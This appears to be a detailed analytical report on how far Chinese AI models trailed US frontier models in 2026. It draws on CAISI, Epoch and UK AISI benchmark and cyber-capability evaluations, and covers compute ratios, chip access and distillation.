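V4 Pro was the best Chinese model CAISI had tested. It beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, and scored within a point of it on GPQA. But on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking test, it was 14 to 17 points behind Opus 4.6 and 33 to 39 points behind GPT-5.5.

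CAISI concluded that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, eight and a half months before V4. It also fitted trend lines through the best US and Chinese models, using 35 models and 16 benchmarks, and found that the Chinese line trailed by roughly eight months.

CAISI presented its eight-month estimate as a correction to DeepSeek, whose own data, it wrote, showed V4 to be about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. DeepSeek's benchmark table does give that impression, with V4 Pro scoring 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified against 80.8% for Opus 4.6 and earning the highest rating in competitive programming. But DeepSeek wrote that V4's reasoning fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggested a lag of "approximately 3 to 6 months", closer to CAISI's eight than to parity. On 30 coding tasks taken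 from DeepSeek engineers' own work, V4 solved 67% and Opus 4.5, then exactly five months old, solved 70%.

### What 460 points mean

Like Epoch, CAISI used item response theory to put all the models on one scale, but it left out the slope and gave each question or task its own difficulty *δ*. The *odds* of solving a task are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For a model with capability *θ*, they come to e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in capability. CAISI converts capability into Elo points, although the models never compete with one another. It says that every 200 points triple the odds. On the standard Elo scale the factor is 3.16, the square root of ten, so 400 points multiply the odds by ten:

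ratio of odds = 10^(gap in points / 400)

GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of V4 Pro, so its odds of solving any given task were about 14 times as good. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the range for that ratio is about 11 to 18. GPT-5.5 would solve 93% of tasks that V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving, and 61% of those that V4 Pro had a 10% chance of solving. Opus 4.6 was 199 points ahead of V4 Pro, so its odds were about three times as good.

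The ratios in the table look smaller than 14. On the hacking test, GPT-5.5's odds were 2.4 to 1 and V4's about 0.5 to 1, a ratio of about five. This is partly because a benchmark mixes tasks that both models do easily with tasks that neither can do, which dilutes the difference. But on FrontierScience the ratio was 1.3. The figure of 14 averages over fields in which V4's performance was very uneven, and CAISI's formula can't represent that unevenness because it assigns each model a single capability value.

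The average also depends on the weights. CAISI weighted the five fields equally, and the benchmarks equally within each field. Of the nine tests in the table, ARC-AGI-2 is the only test of abstract reasoning and CTF-Archive-Diamond the only test of hacking, so these two and PortBench, the three on which V4 did worst, would make up half of its score. A tester who cared mainly about mathematics and science would have reported a much shorter lag. For judging the risk of losing control, though, CAISI's emphasis on hacking and unfamiliar software work is reasonable.

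### Objections to the evaluation

Nobody outside CAISI could check PortBench, because CAISI had not published the benchmark's tasks or a full description of it. CAISI also belongs to the department that writes the export controls, so a sceptic could reasonably suspect that it had picked tests on which a Chinese model would do badly.

Several facts weigh against this. CAISI says it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to make sure it was running the model properly. V4 also did badly on ARC-AGI-2, whose questions come from an independent foundation. The UK AI Security Institute later tested V4 Pro's hacking separately, which gives a check from another government. Developers also can't tune a model to private questions, which is a large advantage of using them.

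The table is weak evidence that V4's good public scores came from such tuning. V4 scored 30 points lower on PortBench, a private coding test, than on SWE-bench Verified, a public one. But GPT-5.4 mini's score fell by 32 points, and Opus 4.6's by 19. If DeepSeek had tuned its model to the public test much more than US companies had, V4's score should have fallen further than that of an American model of similar strength. A simpler explanation is that PortBench is harder and therefore separates strong models from weaker ones better.

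Two details make the result less certain. CAISI ran only some of the hacking challenges on V4 and estimated the rest with its statistical model, so the one score for that field is partly a prediction. V4 also scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified in CAISI's set-up, almost 7 points below DeepSeek's own figure, while Opus 4.6 scored only about 2 points below the figure in DeepSeek's table. CAISI says its scores on this test tend to be low because of differences in instructions, tools and token limits. Its set-up may have suited V4 less well than DeepSeek's did, and the same could be true of the other agent tests.

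The cost comparison is easier to criticize. CAISI excluded any US model that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. That left only GPT-5.4 mini, so the evaluation compared two cheap models and left out the expensive American ones that V4's customers might otherwise have bought. In CAISI's defence, comparing prices makes sense only between models of similar ability, and GPT-5.4 mini's overall score was close to V4's. V4 also cost less on five of the seven benchmarks CAISI could use, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

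Those results soon went out of date because CAISI used launch prices, which DeepSeek permanently cut to a quarter in May. At the lower prices, V4 would have been 65% to 88% cheaper on all seven benchmarks, assuming OpenAI's price stayed the same. In August, DeepSeek's daytime prices returned to roughly the launch level.

### Four months or seven

Epoch AI's May estimate of a four-month gap seems inconsistent with its average gap of 8 points, which the frontier would take more than six months to gain at its usual pace. The scores behind the estimate help explain the difference. The table shows the best open-weight and closed models in Epoch's data up to V4's release.

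| From (2026) | Best open-weight model | ECI | Best closed model | ECI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Jan | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.5 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.2 | 7.7 |
| 27 Jan | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.2 | 6.0 |
| 5 Feb | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.9 | 7.7 |
| 19 Feb | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 8.4 |
| 5 Mar | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.7 | 9.5 |
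| 7 Apr | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.7 | 7.8 |
| 20 Apr | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.7 | 6.1 |
| 23 Apr | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 7.8 |

All the open-weight leaders in this period were Chinese, and no closed Chinese model in the data beat them by a meaningful margin, so the open-weight lag was effectively China's lag. The daily gap in the table averages about 8 points, as Epoch reported.

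The lag in months is harder to reproduce. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April, five months after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, the first US model that was clearly better. The same calculation for Kimi K2.5, released in January, gives 5.7 months, counting from GPT-5. Both figures are minimums for the lag, and both are above four months.

Epoch's treatment of uncertainty could account for the rest. If Epoch ignored differences that were not statistically significant, as it did in October 2025, it could have counted Kimi K2.6 as level with considerably better models, because K2.6's score had a range of 148 to 159. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for example, scored 2 points more than K2.6 and was 4.3 months older. A rule like this shortens the lag in months but doesn't change the average gap in points.

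The gap in months also depends on whether the frontier's pace includes Gemini 3 Pro, which raised the US record by about 3 points in a single day in November 2025. With that jump, the frontier rose by about 9 points in the five months to GPT-5.5 Pro, or 22 points a year, and would gain 8 points in a little over four months. Without it, the pace was 14 points a year, and gaining 8 points would take seven months. Both calculations are valid, but the slower pace is the better guide to the future because it matches the average since 2024.

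Epoch and CAISI disagreed less about capability than their headline figures suggest. CAISI judged V4 to be about as good as GPT-5, which scores 150 on Epoch's index, where Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6. Both placed the best Chinese models of April between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro, released that November. The gap is over eight months counting from GPT-5 and about five counting from Gemini 3 Pro, and much of the dispute was over which to count from. For the spring of 2026, four months is probably too short, and eight is near the upper end of the range.

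### How a 3% gap can be an eight-month lag

The most optimistic figures for China were percentages. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, concluded that the gap between the best US and Chinese models had "effectively closed". On the public leaderboard it used, the best US model was 2.7% ahead in March, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily.

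Bloomberg Intelligence put China 15% behind the US early in 2026 and 9% behind in May. The June figure was 6%, after Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had topped a ranking for coding agents, as the news site ChinaTechNews reported in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the figure was about 3%, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

A percentage of a rating means very little, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. On CAISI's scale, V4's 800 points are 37% below GPT-5.5's 1,260. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink that gap to 20% without changing the odds between any two models. On Epoch's index, Kimi K2.6 was only 5% below GPT-5.5 Pro, but US companies took at least five months to gain that 5%. On a leaderboard where the best models have Elo ratings of around 1,500, a 2.7% lead would be about 40 points, and voters would prefer the better model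 56% of the time. Such votes are mostly about everyday requests, which many models now handle well.

Percentages of tasks solved do have a real zero, but they can't exceed 100%. The table shows how two models' percentages compare when one model's odds of solving a task are always 14 times the other's, which is the gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro on CAISI's scale.

| Follower solves | Leader solves | Gap in percentage points |
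|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 51 |
| 50% | 93% | 43 |
| 80% | 98% | 18 |
| 90% | 99% | 9 |
| 97% | 99.8% | 3 |

The difference in ability is the same in every row, but the gap falls from 51 points to 3 as the tasks get easier. CAISI's own results show this effect, with V4 averaging only 2 points behind GPT-5.5 on the three mathematics tests in the same evaluation that put it eight months behind overall. The percentage gap also shrinks over time if both countries' models improve and the tests stay the same, even if the follower remains just as many months behind.

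Neither news report explains how Bloomberg Intelligence calculates its figure, so it is unclear how much of the fall from 15% to 3% came from this effect. Some of the progress was real, since the lag on Epoch's index fell by about a third between Kimi K2.5 in January and Kimi K3 in July, but Bloomberg's figure had already fallen by more than half by June. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that Chinese models were broadly comparable in basic abilities but weaker in difficult reasoning and tool use, much as CAISI had found.

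The percentages are more useful for predicting sales. A customer with routine work gains little from a model that solves 99% of it instead of 97%, and may well choose the cheaper one. China Daily reports that V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models, in the 30 days to early October. The harder tests are a better guide to when a Chinese developer could make a critical attempt, because the leading models' scores on them still differ.

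## July to September 2026: Kimi K3 and the cyber tests

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, a week after OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol. Within days, users were ranking K3 with the best American models, and the news site Axios declared that the US lead was gone. British and US government testers measured how well K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 could hack. Both trailed the newest US models by a wide margin but performed about as well as US models from a few months earlier.

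### What Moonshot released

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek's V4 Pro. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, according to Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026). *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on how models access long texts, reports that K3 activates 104 billion parameters per token. V4 Pro activates 49 billion, so K3 needs about twice as much computation per token.

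K3 can process up to a million tokens at once, and it accepts images. Of its 93 layers, 69 condense all the earlier text into a summary of fixed size, so their computation per token doesn't grow with the length of the text. The other 24 can access the whole text. Moonshot estimates that its changes to the design, training methods and data let it use compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as it did for Kimi K2. It also says an early version of K3 did most of the team's late-stage work on *kernels*, the low-level programs that run calculations on AI chips.

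Moonshot promised the weights by 27 July and published them on 26 July. Anyone could then download K3, but few could run it well, because Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 linked AI chips. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens to use K3 through its own service, more than four times V4 Pro's launch price. The Decoder, a technology news site, put the average cost per task at $0.94, about the same as Sol and half as much as Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

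### Moonshot's own comparisons

Moonshot published scores on 35 benchmarks. The main American models in the comparison were Opus 4.8 (released 28 May), Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 (9 June) and Sol (9 July). The table shows how many benchmarks K3 beat each of them on.

| Field | Benchmarks | K3 beat Opus 4.8 | K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol | K3 beat Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
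| Agent tasks | 12 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Vision | 12 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 35 | 30 | 19 | 12 |

Some of K3's wins were narrow. It beat Sol by 0.2 points on one coding test and Fable 5 by 0.1 on a spreadsheet test. Its clearest weakness was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, where it scored 43.5% against 49.8% for Opus 4.8 and 53.3% for Fable 5. Moonshot itself wrote that K3's overall performance "still trails" Fable 5 and Sol, and that users would notice the difference.

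Fortune (2026) reported that Moonshot claimed K3 had "substantially outperformed" Opus 4.8 and Sol. But Moonshot's announcement used those words only for K3's results on a four-task test of writing kernels.

The choice of tests also favoured K3. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 cover vision or agent tasks, none covers hacking, biology or chemistry, and none is a serious test of mathematics. Fable 5's scores may also understate its ability, because on at least one test the weaker Opus 4.8 answered when Fable 5's usage policy made it refuse a request.

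### Whether the US lead had gone

Outside rankings broadly supported Moonshot's claims. K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Fable 5 and Sol. It ranked first in Arena's user votes for front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). It also beat the standard version of Opus 4.8 and tied with Sol in Arena's general text ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

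K3 took first place on Arena by a small margin. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* gives it a web development rating of 1,678, compared with 1,634 for Fable 5, so voters would prefer K3 to Fable 5 about 56% of the time.

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* cited the Arena results and K3's price to argue that America's "commanding lead" was gone. It noted CAISI's estimate from that spring that DeepSeek's V4 was about eight months behind, and suggested that this gap "may have collapsed". But CAISI's tests and Arena's votes measure different things, so a Chinese model could top one ranking even if the overall lag had not changed much.

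On Epoch's index, the overall lag shrank only a little, from 6.0 months for Qwen3.7-Max in May to 5.3 months for K3. The day after K3's launch, scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for it, nearly two points below Epoch's later figure. Both scores match K3 with GPT-5.3 Codex and give the same lag.

scaling01 also measured how fast each company's best models had been improving. Moonshot was gaining 13.8 points a year and OpenAI 14.3. Anthropic was gaining 18.1 points a year even without counting Mythos Preview. Z.ai, at 16.2, was faster than OpenAI but slower than Anthropic. On these trends, Chinese models would not catch up with American ones at all, though K3 alone could not show whether Chinese progress was speeding up.

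Axios's claim about the market was better supported, because K3 was much closer to the frontier on the everyday coding and office work that makes up most of the Artificial Analysis index.

### GLM-5.2, the model before K3

Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, had already prompted a similar claim. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, called it "as good as the currently available models from OpenAI and Anthropic", The Next Web (2026) reported on 2 July. A few weeks earlier he had put the US lead at six to nine months. The word "available" may have excluded Fable 5, because Anthropic had suspended access to it in June after the US government restricted who could use it, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a newsletter article on GLM-5.2.

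CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, did not support Sacks. It found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before it. In hacking, GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier, about level with Opus 4.6, which came out four months before it.

| Benchmark (% score) | Subject | GLM-5.2 | V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
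| ExploitBench | Hacking | 21 | No score | 38 | 57 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 39 | 32 | 48 | 66 |
| PortBench (private) | Software engineering | 42 | 44 | 61 | 80 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 75 | 74 | 87 | 90 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 91 | 90 | 91 | 93 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 98 | 96 | 96 | 95 |

Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench it scored 19 points below Opus 4.8 and no better than V4 Pro. In mathematics it matched the best models, but only when CAISI used an instruction that Z.ai had written for such problems. Without that instruction, its scores were 5–10% lower.

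### The British study of open-weight models

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) was the British institute's first public analysis of this gap. It compared GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro with closed models on 70 short tasks, each testing a particular hacking skill. The easiest 18 require some technical background, and the hardest 8 require at least ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at every task.

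At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also tested the models on long simulated attacks. The main one, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on an imitation corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that it would take an expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had not been at the frontier in hacking. V4 Pro was therefore more than seven months behind on this attack.

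AISI estimated the overall lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for the open-weight models it had tested from January to September 2025. The new estimate leaves out V4 Pro's worse result on the long attack. The 2025 figures come from internal tests that AISI has not published in detail, and the new ones come from tests of two models. The gap in hacking probably narrowed, since CAISI also found GLM-5.2 four months behind, but the size of the change is uncertain.

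AISI could not say why the lag was longer on the long attacks. A model may stop because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it can't keep a plan going for hours, and the record of its progress doesn't show which. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which fits either explanation. Jack Clark suspects, in issue 465 of his newsletter *Import AI*, that open-weight models sometimes generalize less well than their scores suggest. Clark co-founded Anthropic, whose models compete with these, but CAISI had seen the same pattern in the longer lags on agent tasks. AISI gave the long attacks less weight because it had few of them.

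AISI may also have slightly underestimated open-weight models, because it did not adjust its set-up to get the most out of them. The simulated networks had no defenders, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company. AISI also warned against applying the results to abilities other than hacking.

The study's most important caveat was that its results did not show how long Chinese models would take to match the latest US models. It found Chinese models level with US models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever observed. AISI was mainly interested in this forward-looking gap, rather than the backward-looking gap the study measured, because it is the time defenders have to prepare before similar abilities spread without safeguards.

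The Chinese models' lower cost partly made up for their weaker performance. At the developers' advertised prices, one run of the long attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 V4 Pro runs for the price of one Opus run, although repetition doesn't help with a step the model never completes.

### Kimi K3's cyber results

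The UK and US government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested K3 together and published the results on 23 July, three days before the weights came out. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests, ExploitBench and The Last Ones. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, presents a model with 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack.

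The table adds exact ExploitBench scores from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws that led to full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
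| Complete attacks in ten attempts | None reported | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, but the improvement on ExploitBench is less certain than the table suggests. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, which differs by three points from its score in the table. That is a large difference between two runs of the same model when K3 led it by eight points.

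K3 completed the 32-step attack once, which no open-weight model had done before in the institutes' published tests. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, but it shows that K3 could sometimes carry out a long attack without help. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks if someone gave it initial access.

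A long attack also magnifies small differences in reliability. If all 32 steps were equally hard and a single failure ended the attempt, a model that succeeded at 93% of the steps would finish one attack in ten, and a model that succeeded at 98.5% would finish six in ten. The actual steps get harder, as TechInformed notes, so K3 did less than half of the work by reaching step 17 on average.

Neither institute converted K3's results into months, but AISI's earlier tests allow a rough estimate. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), which summarizes those tests, reports an average of 16 steps for Opus 4.6 and 22 for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts. K3's 17 steps fall between those two averages, so its lag on this attack was between 3.3 and just over 5 months. GLM-5.2 had lagged by almost 7 months on the same attack.

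K3 could therefore be far below the best US models but only a few months behind them, because most of the gap had appeared since April. Mythos Preview kept improving, and AISI reported in May that a newer version completed the attack in six of ten attempts.

The Decoder suggests a different reason for K3's weak results. A White House official has alleged that Moonshot trained K3 on answers from Anthropic's models. If so, those answers would have included little advanced hacking, because Anthropic blocks such requests. That is possible, but K3's estimated lag on The Last Ones is about the same as its lag on Epoch's general index, so its weak hacking results may not need a special explanation.

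CAISI also placed K3 on its overall scale for hacking ability, with a much wider uncertainty range than for other models. Because of the way Moonshot hosted K3, the institutes could run only some of their tests, and the overall estimate relies on ExploitBench alone. A model that is unusually weak at attacking browsers would therefore appear weak at hacking in general. The estimate for GLM-5.2 drew on more tests, so it is more reliable.

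The institutes turned off the outer safeguards on the US models to measure their full capabilities, but the public can't use those models without the safeguards. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and anyone with the weights can remove safeguards. For a criminal without special access, the gap between K3 and the best US models was therefore smaller than the table shows.

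### GLM-5.3 and the new US models

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, with about 750 billion parameters, and Z.ai improved it only by extending the later stages of training. Z.ai said it used more training environments, more varied tasks and more compute, as quoted in Interconnects' newsletter article *GLM-5.3* (2026).

According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai built the automatic graders for this training without showing them the reference solution, and trusted a grader only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one. GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index, 7 more than GLM-5.2 and the same as K3, which has almost four times as many parameters.

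Z.ai let selected security companies test the model first and held back the weights for about two weeks because people might use it for hacking. The delay was shorter than at OpenAI and Anthropic, which hold finished models back for months, according to both ChinaTalk and Interconnects. Z.ai usually waits only days, according to Interconnects.

scaling01 had made the same point in July, writing that nobody would be talking about China catching up if OpenAI and Anthropic had already released GPT-6 and Fable 5.1. Both came out in the first days of September. Artificial Analysis (2026) found GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at the top of its index, 6 points above Sol. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 overtook them on 22 September, around the time that the Chinese company Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

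| Model | Country | Artificial Analysis index, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | United States | 58 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | United States | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | United States | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | United States | 47 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | China | 46.3 (Xiaomi's figure) |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 45 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 44 |

These scores can't be compared with those from August, because Artificial Analysis had replaced some of the tests with harder ones. GLM-5.3's score fell from 60 to 45 although the model hadn't changed, and Artificial Analysis gives it 32 on a later version. In the September table, the best Chinese model was still just below Sol, which was by then more than ten weeks old. If Fable 5 still ranked above Sol, as it had in July, a better US model had been available for about three and a half months. That is longer than scaling01's estimate of under two months for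 K3, on the index that had been most favorable to Chinese models.

The gap was wider in hacking. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench without its safeguards, compared with 78.5% for Sol. OpenAI ran this test itself and acknowledged that exposure to old flaws could have affected the results, so it also tested Astra on newly discovered ones. K3 had scored 32.2% on ExploitBench.

Astra scored 167 on Epoch's index, nearly 10 points above K3. GPT-5.3 Codex, the US model that K3 had matched in July, was almost seven months old when Astra came out. If GLM-5.3 matched K3 on Epoch's index too, it was about six months behind at its release. If Chinese models improved from K3's score at Moonshot's earlier pace of 13.8 points a year, one would match Astra around the end of March 2027, almost seven months after its release.

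## Why the lag stayed at months: compute, rented chips, fast-following and efficiency

Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, and Kimi K3 was about five months behind when it came out. Both lags are shorter than expected given the gap in compute. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the top US labs have access to about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs. According to ChinaTalk's account of the estimate, that advantage alone should put the United States about 13 months ahead.

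IFP attributes the missing six months or so to distillation. Others give more credit to the skill of Chinese researchers, or to ideas that spread from US labs without anyone copying a model. Chinese labs also had many more American chips than the export controls were meant to allow, although IFP's ratio already accounts for rented chips.

### How a 16-fold advantage becomes 13 months

Converting a compute ratio into months requires knowing how fast the leaders' *effective compute* is growing. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better methods. If researchers find a way to train an equally good model with half the compute, their effective compute doubles with the same chips.

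Suppose a follower has the leader's methods but a sixteenth of its compute. The follower can then train models as good as the leader's were when the leader had a sixteenth of its present effective compute. The expected lead is the time the leader has taken to grow 16-fold since then:

expected lead in months = 12 × log(compute ratio) / log(yearly growth factor)

A 16-fold ratio corresponds to a 13-month lag if effective compute grows about 13-fold a year. That rate is plausible. Amodei estimates that better algorithms add about fourfold a year, as do Patel and colleagues, so the compute used for the best models would have to grow a little over threefold a year.

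IFP then estimated that Chinese labs win back about 6.5 months of the lead through distillation. The estimate relied on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with small models trained on R1's answers. In the formula, that corresponds to a factor of four. 80,000 Hours, which researches careers and AI risk, also compares the effect to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

Subtracting 6.5 months from 13 leaves a lag of 6.5 months, close to Epoch's average. But this agreement could be partly luck, because the calculation ignores everything else that affects the lag. ChinaTalk estimates that US labs' true lead is about nine months, because they hold back finished models. If compute alone should produce a 13-month lead, then distillation and all other factors together shorten it by only about four months.

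### Testing the assumptions

The expected lead depends heavily on whose compute one counts. Just Security, a law and policy site, cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that put the US share of the world's high-end AI compute at 74% and China's at 14%, a ratio of 5.3. Epoch AI assumes a tenfold gap in its analysis of labs with little compute. 80,000 Hours reports that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. The table applies the formula to each ratio, with effective compute growing 13-fold a year.

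| What the ratio compares | Source | Ratio | Expected US lead (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-end compute in each country | Federal Reserve, cited by Just Security | 5.3 | 8 |
| Labs at the frontier and labs with little compute | Epoch AI | 10 | 11 |
| Top US labs and Chinese labs, including rented chips | IFP, cited by ChinaTalk | 16 | 13 |
| Computing power that each country makes | 80,000 Hours | 50 | 18 |

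Based on the Federal Reserve's figures, the difference in compute alone would give the US a lead of about eight months, so distillation is hardly needed to explain the size of the gap. IFP's comparison is more relevant than the Federal Reserve's national totals, which include chips that AI labs don't use.

But labs spend only part of their compute on training. US companies need a lot of theirs to serve many more users, and Chinese companies have sometimes let their users wait. In the summer of 2025, Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported that Moonshot had acknowledged complaints that Kimi K2 was slow, and that DeepSeek had delayed a model to avoid similar trouble. The gap in training compute could therefore be smaller than 16-fold, but Epoch's estimates don't settle the question. They put GPT-5's training compute at about 16 times K2 Thinking's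 but only four times Qwen3-Max's, and the figures for GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max are speculative.

The growth rate matters just as much. If effective compute grew only half as fast, a 16-fold advantage would be worth 18 months. But a post on the forum LessWrong, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests that the compute needed to match an existing model may fall 60-fold a year. One reader calculated that some of the post's results imply a fall of 16- to 26-fold a year, and thought the post's estimate was too high but the more usual threefold figure too low.

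If methods improved 16- to 60-fold a year and training compute still grew threefold, the expected lead would be only about six to eight months. Distillation may still have helped shorten the lead, because some of the models that caught up with so little compute may have learned from stronger ones. The faster rates would then already include part of distillation's effect.

DeepSeek's record provides a rough check on IFP's factor of four. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 after 14 months with about a twentieth of the compute. If algorithms improved fourfold a year, that would explain a factor of five over that time and leave a factor of about four unexplained. V4 Pro, which CAISI rated about as good as GPT-5, came eight and a half months after it and used a seventh of the compute, which leaves a factor of about 2.5. Both remainders are in the same range as IFP's figure. They also include DeepSeek's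 own inventions, other kinds of fast-following and any errors in the compute estimates, so distillation alone may have contributed less.

### Where the chips came from

Chinese labs were never fully cut off from American chips. They could legally buy A100s before the first export rule, A800s and H800s until November 2023, and H20s until April 2025, and they kept what they had bought. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI compute at the end of 2027. It also reports that Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards for AI in 2026. Nvidia designed these cards for games and graphics work, and they perform just under the export limits.

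Smugglers brought banned chips into China. Mint reported that $1 billion worth entered between April and late July 2025. At about $32,000 per chip, the price implied by Patel and colleagues' estimate for DeepSeek's servers, $1 billion would buy around 31,000 chips, 15 times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. The true number was probably lower, since smugglers charge extra for their risk. One network described by 80,000 Hours smuggled or tried to smuggle at least $160 million worth of chips, replacing Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

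Enforcement could reduce this trade. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

Renting chips in data centres abroad was the largest channel, according to 80,000 Hours, and it was legal until November 2026. Tencent arranged to rent top chips from the US company Oracle, and ByteDance ran a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway. Most of the rented compute was in Malaysia and Singapore.

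In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers. Sending their training data over the internet could have taken months, so each carried a suitcase with 15 hard drives. They planned to train a model there and fly home with it. At the usual eight chips per server, they had rented about 2,400 chips, slightly more than DeepSeek used to train V3.

These cases show that a single lab could rent enough compute for a serious training run, but not how much compute Chinese labs rented in total. A rough calculation suggests that access to American chips shortens the US lead by about five months, nearly as much as IFP credits to distillation. If China lost the two-thirds of its compute that comes from American chips, IFP's ratio would rise from 16 to 48, and the expected US lead would rise from 13 months to 18. This calculation applies a forecast for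 2027 to IFP's present ratio, so it indicates only the order of magnitude.

After Kimi K3 came out, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said that Chinese companies could easily rent chips abroad, which made some of the restrictions pointless (The Decoder, *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*). The Council on Foreign Relations discussion *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* concluded that China was becoming more reliant on US technology just to stay six to eight months behind.

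### What US companies reported about distillation

Developers often distil models with permission. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that OpenAI offers customers distillation tools and that the Allen Institute for AI used distillation to develop Olmo 3, an open-weight model. US companies object to *adversarial distillation*, in which a competitor collects a model's answers without permission, often through many fake accounts.

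Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all reported such campaigns by Chinese companies. Anthropic's report was the most detailed, according to the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026), who testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with its models by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, through over 24,000 accounts. MiniMax was responsible for about 13 million of the exchanges and focused on coding agents.

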